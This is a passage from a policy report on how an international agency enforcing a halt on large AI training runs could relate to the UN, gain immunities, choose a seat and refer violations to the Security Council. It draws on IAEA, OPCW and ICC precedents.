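The UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001) reproduces the OPCW agreement, which describes the OPCW as an "independent, autonomous" organization "in relationship to" the UN. The agreement does not use the word "aegis", and several of its clauses are looser than the IAEA's. The OPCW must follow the UN's standard financial practices as far as practicable, but it does not have to submit its budget to the UN. It must send every request for an International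 Court of Justice opinion to the General Assembly, which decides whether to forward it.

The OPCW's governing bodies also control what reaches the Security Council. The Executive Council brings grave and urgent cases to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council through the Secretary-General, and the full conference of member states brings other grave cases the same way. The Director-General needs a mandate from the Executive Council even to give the Security Council information in person, a condition the IAEA agreement does not contain. If a halt agency adopted the OPCW's rules and had a council of the United States and China that acted by consensus, either country could prevent the agency's head from telling the Security Council anything about it.

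One OPCW clause would be especially valuable to a halt agency. When someone alleges that chemical weapons have been used in a country outside the convention, the OPCW must cooperate closely with the Secretary-General and, if asked, make its resources available. Its inspectors could therefore have a role where their treaty does not apply, although the clause does not oblige the country to let them in. A similar arrangement could involve a halt agency's experts in a suspected case in a non-member state. A club body with no agreement would have to improvise one during the crisis.

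The UN and the OPCW took a long time to conclude their relationship agreement. The General Assembly asked for negotiations in May 1997, the two organizations signed in October 2000, and the Assembly approved the text in September 2001. The IAEA's agreement took about ten months from the Assembly's authorization to entry into force. The OPCW was able to work during the delay, and its conference held its fourth session in 1999. According to the OPCW decision approving the agreement, its Executive Council had also authorized signature for provisional application, so the terms applied from the day of signing. States could therefore open a halt agency first and negotiate its relationship agreement with the UN while inspectors were already at work.

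Membership rules can matter more than anything in the relationship agreement. The Charter does not prescribe who may join a specialized agency, so each agency's own treaty sets its membership rules. The IAEA's Statute limited initial membership to states that belonged to the UN or to one of its specialized agencies. Bechhoefer and Stein pointed out that this excluded Communist China, North Korea and East Germany, among others. The People's Republic now holds China's seat in the UN, so a halt treaty with the same rule would exclude Taiwan instead. An agency inside the UN system would therefore need the side arrangement in Scher and colleagues' draft as much as one outside it.

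| | Specialized agency | IAEA | OPCW | Club body with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the agreement with the UN | Economic and Social Council, General Assembly and the agency | General Assembly and the IAEA's General Conference | General Assembly and the OPCW's conference of member states | Nobody |
| Who sees the budget | Assembly examines the administrative budget and may make recommendations | Assembly may make recommendations on administrative aspects | Its members; no duty to send it to the UN | Its members |
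| Whom it reports to | Economic and Social Council, and other UN bodies if its agreement provides for this | Assembly every year; Security Council and Economic and Social Council as matters arise | Assembly and Security Council, through the Secretary-General | Its members, any of which can go to the Security Council |
| Who may join | Whoever its own treaty admits | At first, members of the UN or a specialized agency; later, others by vote | States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention | Whoever the founders admit |
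| How it can get a World Court opinion | Directly, if the Assembly authorizes it | Directly, if the Assembly authorizes it | Assembly decides on each request | Only if the Assembly or Security Council asks for one |

### Adapting four clauses to a halt agency

Most of the IAEA agreement would need little more than a change of name, but drafters would have to decide how to handle secret chip data, urgent notice, amendment and termination.

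A halt agency would hold a register of the world's large chip clusters and details of how companies train their models. Copying Articles II and IX would let it withhold this information from everyone except the Security Council. Most of the Council's members rotate, so many governments could see the clusters' locations over time, and under a treaty that permits military strikes on data centres, they could use those locations to choose targets. The OPCW's wording offers more protection, because the OPCW gives the Security Council information "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", which has its own confidentiality rules. A third option would be to give the Council the agency's findings and the evidence for them, such as the estimated size of a banned run, while withholding site plans and model details. This seems the best choice, because the Council needs enough information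 to judge whether a violation took place but rarely needs the layout of the building. However, members with no access to the underlying data would have to trust the agency, and a government that wanted to avoid acting could use the missing details as an excuse.

The IAEA's duty to notify the Security Council has no deadline, which is tolerable when a state needs months or years to build a weapon. AI training can be much faster. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 28 hours. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about three days. Scher and colleagues' draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, so the run could finish before the explanation was due. A halt agency's notification clause could require notice within 24 hours of credible evidence that a banned run was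 under way.

The drafters would then have to decide who sends the notice. If the executive council must approve it, a suspected state with a veto can block it. If the Director-General can send it alone, a false alarm could cause a crisis. One way to reduce both risks is for the Director-General to tell the Security Council what inspectors had seen, and for the executive council to decide later whether it amounted to a violation. The Security Council's members could still read a rapid notice and do nothing, and no wording in a relationship agreement can prevent that.

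Amendments to the IAEA agreement need approval from the agency's General Conference and the UN General Assembly. The Assembly holds one regular session a year, and special sessions need a request from the Security Council or a majority of UN members. This is too slow for anything that changes with the technology, so training limits should stay out of the relationship agreement. Reporting formats, secure channels and contact points could go into arrangements between the heads of the two organizations, which Article XXII of the IAEA agreement already allows. Putting the 24-hour deadline in the main agreement would make it hard to weaken but also hard to shorten when chips get faster. A sensible compromise would be to make 24 hours the maximum in the agreement and let the two heads set a shorter time.

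Neither the IAEA's agreement nor the OPCW's has a termination clause. A halt agency's agreement could also omit one, which would make it hard to end, since general treaty law allows withdrawal from a treaty with no exit clause only in limited circumstances. Or it could let either side end the agreement with, say, two years' notice, while keeping the duty to protect secrets in force afterwards. With an exit clause, a government that had turned against the UN could demand that the agreement be ended instead of leaving the halt itself. But that government could also threaten to seek termination whenever the agency was about to report it to the Security Council. If the agency's treaty separately required it to report violations to the Council, that duty would continue after the relationship agreement ended, and the threat would be much weaker.

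## What host-state agreements and immunities protect

To keep local police out of its offices, a halt agency would need commitments from individual governments, above all from its host country. A relationship agreement with the UN would not provide that protection. A host-state agreement is a treaty between an organization and the country where it has its seat. It covers premises, entry, taxes and immunities. The immunities protect the organization, its staff, papers and property from national courts and police.

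Inspectors need this protection more than most international officials do, because their findings can be very costly to a government or a company. Suppose a halt agency in Vienna was about to report that a company had trained a banned model. The company might ask an Austrian court to block the report as a breach of trade secrets, or another government might press Austria to seize the evidence. Host agreements usually guard against this kind of interference in five ways:

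- Delegates, staff and inspectors may enter the country, even if its government dislikes the states they come from.
- Police and other officials may not enter the premises without the agency's consent.
- Nobody may search or seize the agency's files and equipment.
- Courts may not try people for what they said, wrote or did on official duty, even after they leave the job.
- The agency pays no income tax or customs duty, so the host has fewer ways to squeeze its budget or hold its instruments at the border.

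### Where each placement gets its protection

If the General Assembly created the agency as a UN organ, the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations would cover it from its first day. The convention is based on Article 105 of the Charter, which grants the UN the immunities necessary for its purposes. It had 160 parties at the end of 2014, according to the UN legal yearbook's *Chapter II. Treaties concerning the legal status of the United Nations*. UN members must accede to the convention separately to become parties, and the encyclopedia article *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* notes that 23 states accepted it and its 1947 counterpart only with reservations.

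The General Assembly approved a separate convention for specialized agencies in November 1947, and it had 91 signatories by the end of 1982, according to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988). States accept it agency by agency, so existing parties would have to extend it to a halt agency. The United States has never joined. The agency's protection there would rest on a 1945 statute that lets the president grant an organization immunities and later withdraw them, which is a weak basis for inspecting American data centres.

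As an autonomous treaty organization, the IAEA wrote its own agreement on immunities. The text, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), "in general follows" the 1947 convention. The IAEA's board only invited members to accept the agreement "if they see fit", so a state can belong to the IAEA without accepting it. Inspectors get extra protection. They are immune from arrest and from seizure of their baggage, and their papers are inviolable, including when they travel.

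The IAEA's host agreement with Austria makes its headquarters extraterritorial and puts the site under the agency's control. Austrian law still applies inside, except where the agreement provides otherwise. Under the agreement, Austria cannot evict the agency, because only the IAEA can decide to move its permanent headquarters.

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention chose a better way to protect inspectors by putting the main protections in the treaty's verification annex, which every state accepts when it joins. Inspectors have the inviolability of diplomats, which extends to their records, samples and approved equipment, and members must give them visas valid for at least two years. The convention also requires the OPCW to define its immunities in an agreement with its host country, the Netherlands, and the OPCW's members took up that agreement at their first session, in May 1997.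 The organization still makes agreements with individual countries, such as the *Agreement between the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Hungary* (njt.hu, 2016).

*Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización* (2015), a legal study of the OPCW, found almost no legal conflicts over its immunities, even though its inspections are intrusive. But no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, so the rules had not been tested in the kind of visit most likely to cause a dispute.

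A club body would start with no immunities and would have to negotiate them with each government. Interpol is outside the UN system, yet Austria agreed to make the seat of an Interpol-backed academy inviolable, in a text published by the Austrian Parliament. Premises that the academy uses for meetings elsewhere in Austria, with the government's consent, temporarily count as part of the seat. A club could also copy the chemical weapons annex into its founding treaty, which would protect its inspectors in every member state but not in countries outside the club.

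### When the host controls the door

The United States promised in its 1947 headquarters agreement with the UN not to impede people travelling to UN headquarters on official business. In November 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The UN's lawyers concluded that the refusal broke the agreement, and the Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke that December. In 2025 the United States denied or revoked the visas of Palestinian officials before the Assembly's September session. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and let the Palestinian president Mahmoud Abbas speak by video.

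A third case concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave crimes. Its member states had planned to hold their 2026 assembly at UN headquarters. They moved it to The Hague because the United States had sanctioned some of the court's elected officials and visa restrictions affected some delegations and campaign groups, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

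In each case the organizers got around the refusal, because delegates can meet in another city or speak by video. A halt agency's council could do the same, but its inspectors would have to enter the country where the chips were, and that country would control its own border wherever the agency had its seat. Challenge inspections come at such short notice that inspectors would need to hold visas long before anyone suspected a violation, as inspectors do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

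### Sanctions from outside the host country

The ICC has a supportive host in the Netherlands and a relationship agreement with the UN, but neither stopped the United States from putting the whole court on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026. The US sanctions office, OFAC, recorded the listing in *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a notice that also covers an unrelated freight case. The United States objects to the court's investigations of Americans and of allies, including Israel.

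The United States had already sanctioned 17 persons under the same order, according to the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions (*October 9, 2026*, 2026). *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC* (Darroch, 2026) reports that 13 court staff were sanctioned, so the others were presumably people or groups outside the court. One was Francesca Albanese, a UN-appointed human rights expert, who was sanctioned in July 2025.

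*'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the new measures cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and dollars, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Violators face up to twenty years in prison, according to DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that is suing the administration. The US Treasury issued four licences that allow some dealings, including one for telecommunications and enterprise software. That licence has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state-media summary of a Dutch newspaper's report. If so, the court can keep its American software for now, but only while the US government, which wants to dismantle the court, permits it.

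The Dutch host agreement is of little use here because it restrains Dutch officials, not a bank in New York or a software company in Seattle. The European Union has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the European Commission to use it before the American licence for winding down business expires. The statute could discourage European banks from dropping the court, although a bank with business in both Europe and the United States would then risk punishment in one of them. It could not make American companies supply the court.

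By early December the Dutch government was still seeking a diplomatic solution while asking the 125 member states to prepare measures to keep the court running, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands urges ICC member states to unite against US sanctions* (2026). Diplomacy has its own risks, because the changes under discussion would, according to Darroch, exempt heads of state and government from prosecution, along with citizens of countries that have not joined the court. A campaign group, citing diplomatic sources, accused the Dutch of negotiating away some of the court's powers. A host trying to rescue a halt agency could face similar pressure to accept an exemption for certain companies or military data centres.

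The comparison with the ICC is limited because the United States never joined the court, while a halt agency would need it as a founding member. Sanctions against the agency would be most likely after an American withdrawal or a finding against an American company. But the agency would probably depend on American technology even more than the court does, because it would need advanced chips and the software that runs them to analyse suspected training runs. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), an interview with the scholar Benjamin Thorne, describes the court as a possible "institutional pilot" for American pressure on other bodies. That is speculation, but a halt agency could prepare cheaply by holding money in several currencies, owning its computers and keeping software that works without a foreign supplier.

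### Carrying chip logs across borders

Suppose an inspector copies a month of chip logs at a data centre in Texas and takes them to the agency's laboratory near Vienna, changing planes in London. The logs record how heavily each chip was used every second, which helps show whether someone ran a banned training job. For 10,000 chips, at 100 bytes per chip per second, the logs would come to about 2.6 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

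1. **At the data centre,** immunity cannot help until the inspector has a right to copy the logs. That right has to come from the halt treaty or from a facility agreement with rules for one site. The OPCW has such agreements even with its host country, as Overheid.nl's *Facility Agreement* for a Dutch laboratory shows.
2. **At the airport in Texas,** customs officers might want to examine the drive, or claim that export controls cover it. The IAEA's rules on baggage and papers would protect it only if the United States had accepted them or similar ones. They also refer to "papers and documents", so a new treaty should name digital records explicitly and exempt them from export controls.
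3. **In London,** British law applies. The IAEA text covers journeys, but only in states that have accepted it. The chemical weapons annex protects inspectors' records in transit through any member state. If Britain had joined neither the treaty nor an immunities agreement, the inspector should take a direct flight.
4. **On arrival in Austria,** the host agreement would protect the inspector and the drive if it covered incoming records and equipment.
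5. **In the laboratory,** the protection depends on whether the host agreement covers that building. The IAEA has a separate agreement with Austria for its laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna. The Dutch agreement with the OPCW avoids the problem by defining "Headquarters" to include any OPCW laboratory, as the text on Overheid.nl (1997) shows.

The agency's legal form matters most in Texas. A specialized agency could not rely on the 1947 convention there, and the convention also leaves inspectors' immunity from arrest to a separate annex for each agency. An autonomous treaty organization or a club could cover inspectors' whole journey in its founding treaty. A specialized agency could do the same if its drafters did not rely on the convention alone.

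If officials seized the drive anyway, a legal remedy would be slow. Under the IAEA's immunities agreement, the parties must accept an advisory opinion from the World Court as decisive, but it could take months. The inspector should therefore encrypt the drive and give both the agency and the inspected state a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. A second encrypted copy, kept under joint seal at the data centre, would let the agency recover the evidence if the drive disappeared.

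### Choosing a seat

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of possible host cities for a halt agency, so the judgements below are this report's own. They cover how neutral each host is between the United States and China, what host agreements it already has, how close it is to the chip industry, and how vulnerable the agency would be to sanctions or visa refusals. Being near chip makers would help with recruiting, but it would also give the host a commercial interest in the agency's limits. Secure computing matters little to the choice of city, because the agency would need to build its own offline laboratory anywhere.

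| Seat | Neutrality | Existing agreements | Chip industry | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Good: militarily neutral, though in the EU | Very good: IAEA, its laboratories, nuclear test-ban commission | Little stake in AI chips | US sanctions on banks and software; EU blocking statute available |
| Geneva | Good: neutral and outside the EU | Very good: UN office and many agencies | Little stake in AI chips | Same sanctions, without the EU statute |
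| The Hague | Fair: a US ally | Very good: OPCW and its laboratory, ICC | Home country of ASML, which makes essential chip-making machines | Same as Vienna, as the ICC has found |
| New York | Poor | Very good: UN headquarters | Home country of Nvidia | Washington controls visas, banks and software |
| Singapore | Good: close ties to both | Fair: some international offices | Chip factories and a large chip trade | Heavy reliance on dollar finance |
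| Shanghai | Poor | Fair: seat of the World AI Cooperation Organization | China's leading chip makers nearby | Beijing controls entry and networks; US sanctions could still reach its banks |
| Paired US and Chinese offices | Balanced, but neither host is neutral | Two new bargains | In both leading AI countries | Either host could close its office |

The Hague beat Vienna and Geneva for the OPCW's seat after Dutch lobbying, according to the encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The Hague would be a weaker candidate for an AI halt agency because the Netherlands is already a party to the dispute over chips. The Hague Insider reported that the Dutch parliament has written to the US Congress to oppose proposed limits on ASML's exports to China.

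Vienna looks like the best choice, with Geneva close behind. Austria already hosts a nuclear inspectorate and its laboratories, so negotiators would have tested agreements to copy. They should also get Austria's promises in writing before they commit to the city. The Conference on Disarmament's *Informe del Colaborador de la Presidencia* (1996) records that negotiators of the nuclear test-ban treaty decided to put Austria's commitments into a draft host agreement while the talks were still under way.

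Small offices in the United States and China would also make sense, since most of the inspections would take place there. The agency should not keep the only copy of anything in either office. An encrypted backup of its records in a second neutral country would let it keep working if Vienna became unusable.

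## How referral to the Security Council has worked

When an AI halt agency concludes from chip logs that someone has trained a banned model, it has to tell a body that can act. The IAEA reports breaches to the UN Security Council. Since 1991 the IAEA has dealt with eight countries' breaches of safeguards, its system of nuclear inspections and accounting, and it has referred six of those cases to the Council. One referral led to a binding resolution within four weeks, and another led to nothing. The difference had much more to do with the permanent members' relations with the accused state than with the IAEA's legal powers.

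### What the IAEA must do and what the Council may do

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical help and ask for the return of nuclear equipment. The agency's full membership can also suspend the state's rights by a two-thirds vote.

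The Board makes these findings by simple majority, and no government has a veto. Russia and China voted against findings or referrals in 2011, 2025 and 2026, and lost each time. In the two-country council that Scher and colleagues propose, either member could have blocked all three.

Despite the word "shall", the Board decides in practice whether and when to report non-compliance. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) explains that the standard agreement countries sign under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) provides only that the Board "may" report. The Board waited more than four months to refer Iran's case after finding the country in non-compliance in September 2005, and almost fifteen months after a second finding in June 2025.

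The Security Council has no duty to respond to a referral. To enforce a halt under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, it would first have to agree that an AI training run threatened international peace. UN members are divided over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, according to the Stimson Center, a research organization in Washington.

### The nuclear cases up to 2011

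Iraq's case moved fastest, largely because Iraq had just lost a war. In April 1991 the Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave the IAEA inspection powers well beyond the ordinary ones. Those inspections led to the Board's finding on 18 July, and the Council followed with a new resolution in August. The Council was already enforcing its demands when the referral arrived. Inspectors stayed until December 1998, returned in November 2002, and left again in March 2003 ahead of the American invasion.

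In 1992 Romania's new government reported secret laboratory work by the previous regime, and in December 2003 Libya admitted to its weapons programmes and announced that it would give them up. Both countries cooperated, and the Board reported their cases to the Council for information only. The Board did not report South Korea, which had admitted enriching milligrams of uranium, or Egypt, which had failed to declare some material and facilities. A halt agency would want similar room for leniency, so that a government that discovered an illegal training run would have a reason to admit it.

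North Korea refused a special inspection in early 1993. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, and in May the Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. Direct talks with the United States achieved more, producing a deal in October 1994 that froze North Korea's reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea told inspectors to leave and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and the Board reported it again on 12 February 2003. The Council adopted no resolution until July 2006, when it responded to missile tests. It imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme that October, five days after North Korea's first nuclear explosion and 44 months after the 2003 referral.

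Iran's first case also moved slowly, but it shows what the Council can do when its permanent members agree. The Board reported Iran in February 2006. The Council made its demands in July, imposed sanctions in December, and tightened them several times up to 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour each time. The sanctions stayed in force until Iran accepted limits on its programme in a 2015 deal with six powers and the European Union.

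In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008, and in June 2011 the Board found that Syria had been building an undeclared reactor there. The Board reported Syria to the Council the same day, but the Council adopted no resolution.

UNIDIR found that member states had not openly challenged the inspectors' technical conclusions in any of these cases, even when they disagreed about what to do. That is encouraging for a halt agency, although inspectors may find it harder to prove the purpose of a training run than the presence of uranium.

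### Iran since 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. According to Saudi Gazette, the resolution stated that the matter raised questions "within the competence" of the Security Council. That wording echoes the agency's duty to notify the Council, but the Board put off a formal referral. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined.

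UN sanctions returned that September by another route. The resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal let any party to the deal complain of a serious breach, after which the old sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which usually protects the accused state, protected the sanctions instead. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

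Russia and China refuse to recognize the UN sanctions on Iran. They argue that the 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry removed Iran's nuclear programme from the Council's agenda. Iran's ambassador made the same argument that December, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). According to a United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate later told the Council that Russia and China had blocked its programme of work for March 2026 over the dispute. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a draft resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions. The draft had 11 votes in favour, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

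The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Council met on 27 October, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) says the referral was widely seen as symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. In mid-November inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites.

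| Case | Board's finding | Report to the Council | Council's response | Months from finding to response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | July 1991 | New demands, August 1991 | 1 | Inspections until 1998; invasion in 2003 |
| Romania | June 1992 | For information | None needed | – | Full cooperation |
| North Korea, first report | April 1993 | April 1993 | Call to comply, May 1993 | 1 | Reactor freeze agreed with the US in 1994 |
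| North Korea, second report | February 2003 | February 2003 | Missile resolution, July 2006; nuclear sanctions, October 2006 | 41; 44 | Five more nuclear tests by 2017 |
| Libya | March 2004 | For information | Formal statement, April 2004 | 1 | Programme dismantled |
| Iran, first finding | September 2005 | February 2006 | Demands, July 2006; sanctions, December 2006 | 10; 15 | Limits agreed in 2015; US withdrew in 2018 |
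| Syria | June 2011 | June 2011 | None | – | Little cooperation while the Assad government lasted |
| Iran, second finding | June 2025 | September 2026 | No new measures by mid-November 2026 | 17 and counting | Old sanctions returned by another route; no access to bombed sites |

An average of these delays would mean very little because Iran and North Korea make up half the rows, the same five governments held the vetoes throughout, and every accused state was much weaker than any permanent member. The table also leaves out governments that obeyed the rules because they feared being reported, so it probably understates how well the threat of referral deters violations.

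The cases support a narrower conclusion that the delays were political. The Council can act within days if it wants to. In August 1990, it imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait. The two cases since 2011 have gone worse than most of the earlier ones, and they are probably the better guide for a new agency because the permanent members are now more divided.

The Council's fastest response to a nuclear case, Iraq, took four weeks. A large cluster could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about three days, so referral would be too slow to interrupt a banned run. Referral could still impose lasting penalties on the violator, but stopping the run would require a faster mechanism.

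### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Council's best recent performance came two years after it ignored Syria's reactor. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a UN team that included OPCW experts was already in Damascus, and it confirmed in September that the attackers had used sarin.

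The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on 14 September 2013 on a plan to remove Syria's chemical arsenal, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the plan on 27 September, and the Security Council made it binding the same night. The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. By the end of October Syria had disabled the production equipment it had declared, and the last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

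Inspectors can evidently start work within days in a country that was outside the treaty a month earlier. This took a credible threat of force, a deal between the two most important powers, and a government that saw disarmament as a way to survive. A halt agency could not count on all three, but it could have inspectors, equipment and travel plans ready in case those conditions arose.

The cooperation did not extend to assigning blame. The Council's 2013 resolution provided for Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. In 2015 the Council had set up a joint UN–OPCW body to identify who was using chemical weapons, and it blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including a sarin attack in April 2017. Russia vetoed the body's renewal three times in October and November 2017, the first time two days before the report on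 the sarin attack came out, and the body closed.

The OPCW's members avoided the veto by making two decisions that did not need the Council's approval. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's own staff identify culprits, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. A permanent member can end any investigation that depends on a Council mandate, so a halt treaty should give its agency the power to name violators from the start.

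### Referrals to the International Criminal Court

With the ICC, referrals go in the other direction, from the Council to the court. A referral gives the court authority over crimes in a country that never joined it. The Council referred Darfur, in Sudan, in March 2005, with the United States and China abstaining. It referred Libya unanimously in February 2011, eleven days after the uprising there began. In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria that the other thirteen members supported.

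The Council gave the court little help afterwards. The court issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, but he kept visiting other countries, including some that belonged to the court. The Council did not punish the governments that let him leave. The first conviction over Darfur came in October 2025, more than twenty years after the referral. Both successful referrals also ruled out UN money for the cases.

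The Council could use the same legal method to order a country outside a halt treaty to admit the agency's inspectors. The agency should not assume that the Council would also pay for the inspections or act if the country refused to let the inspectors in.

### Three possible violators

Access to the Council would help most if a company moved its chips to a small country outside the treaty. The agency could not find that country in breach of rules it never accepted. When India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the IAEA had no safeguards breach to refer, and the Council condemned the tests on its own authority. In the AI case, a member state could bring the agency's evidence to the Council. If no permanent member objected, the Council could then impose a chip embargo that also bound countries outside the treaty. The Libyan referral suggests that the Council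 could act quickly.

A permanent member's ally would be harder to deal with. Syria's reactor and Iran's second case suggest that a determined permanent member can block any new action. But permanent members do not always protect their allies. Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran from 2006 to 2010, and China voted for sanctions on North Korea, its treaty ally. Under a halt, the United States and China might abandon an ally more quickly, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten them too. That is a guess, and Russia, Britain and France would also have vetoes.

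Drafters could borrow the reversed veto from the 2015 Iran deal. At the start of the halt, the Council would adopt a list of sanctions that would take effect a fixed number of days after the agency reported a violation, unless the Council voted to stop them. All five permanent members would have to accept this in advance, and they would probably do so only if it exempted them. The arrangement also wouldn't make governments apply the sanctions. In June 2026, nine months after the UN sanctions on Iran returned, eight countries were still urging other governments to enforce them, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). An embargo on AI chips would be much weaker if China or the United States ignored it.

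There is no precedent for referring the United States or China to the Security Council as a violator. The IAEA inspects civilian sites in the five permanent members only under voluntary agreements, and it has never reported any of them for non-compliance. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions, so the violator could veto sanctions against itself.

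After a veto, the General Assembly would have to meet within ten working days, under a rule it adopted in 2022. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes this meeting as a public debate that does not override the veto. In March 2022, 141 countries in the Assembly voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the war continued.

Critics of the UN option can fairly argue that referral has almost no effect in the United States and China, where most frontier AI is built. Placing the agency outside the UN would not fix this, because the main restraint on each country would still be the threat of retaliation by the other.

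Defenders of referral reply that it gives legal cover for action against everyone else. The record supports this when the permanent members agree. After the Council's 2010 resolution on Iran, the European Union, Japan and South Korea added tougher sanctions of their own, which would have been politically harder without a UN decision to cite. This cover would become more valuable as chips spread to more countries. Referral is worth including in a halt treaty, but not if it means losing American or Chinese membership.

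### Enforcement without the Council

A coalition can restrict exports without a UN decision. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan restricted chip-making equipment the following year. A handful of governments could cut off most countries' supply of the best chips, because few companies make them or the machines that produce them. This gives a coalition much more leverage over AI than it had over uranium. The Council's authority would matter more for stopping resale through third countries, searching ships at sea and using force.

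Force is fast, but it can leave inspectors knowing less than before. The 2025 strikes on Iran began a day after the Board's finding, and they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Nobody has verified since then how much survived. In November 2026 the United States and three European powers complained that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. (Two of the governments that did the bombing were Israel's and the one leading the complaint.)

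The problem could be worse with AI. A trained model fits on a few drives, and a government that expected an air strike could send copies elsewhere. Bombing the data centre would destroy the chips but might also end the inspections that could have found the copies.

A coalition acting alone also has nobody to check its evidence. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq without clear authority from the Council, over weapons programmes that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. A halt agency's public findings would make such a mistake less likely, even if a coalition never asked the Council for permission.

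Those findings could also embarrass the coalition. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, the IAEA's Board reported the attack to the Security Council, in a document that the research group Security Council Report lists among the agency's referrals. The Council unanimously condemned Israel a week later. A halt agency with the same duty to notify the Council might have to report a strike by one of its founders.

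## How long international organizations took to establish

The IAEA was established 43 months after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it, and it did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, more than eight years after the proposal. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq carried out its first inspection 67 days after the Security Council called for one. Both bodies were tied to the UN, so placement alone cannot explain the difference. Most of the delay in founding an agency comes from getting hostile governments to negotiate, collecting ratifications, and agreeing on what inspectors may do.

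### Seven bodies compared

The table below counts whole calendar months. It starts each body's clock at the proposal or talks that led most directly to the final text:

- For the WHO, this was a call by Brazil and China at the conference that founded the UN.
- For the OPCW, it was a complete American draft treaty.
- For the ICC, it was the General Assembly's decision, at Trinidad and Tobago's request, to have a court studied.
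- For the nuclear test-ban organization (CTBTO), it was the opening of formal negotiations.

| Body | Placement | Proposal | Agreed text | Entry into force | First inspection or other major step | Months from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Specialized agency | May 1945 | July 1946 | April 1948 | First assembly, June 1948 | 35 (14 to text, 21 to ratify) |
| IAEA | Autonomous treaty organization | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | 43 (34 + 9) |
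| ICC | Autonomous treaty organization | December 1989 | July 1998 | July 2002 | First investigation, June 2004 | 151 (103 + 48) |
| OPCW | Autonomous treaty organization | April 1984 | September 1992 | April 1997 | First inspections, June 1997 | 156 (101 + 55) |
| CTBTO | Autonomous treaty organization | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Secretariat opened, March 1997 | 32 to text; 363 more by December 2026 |
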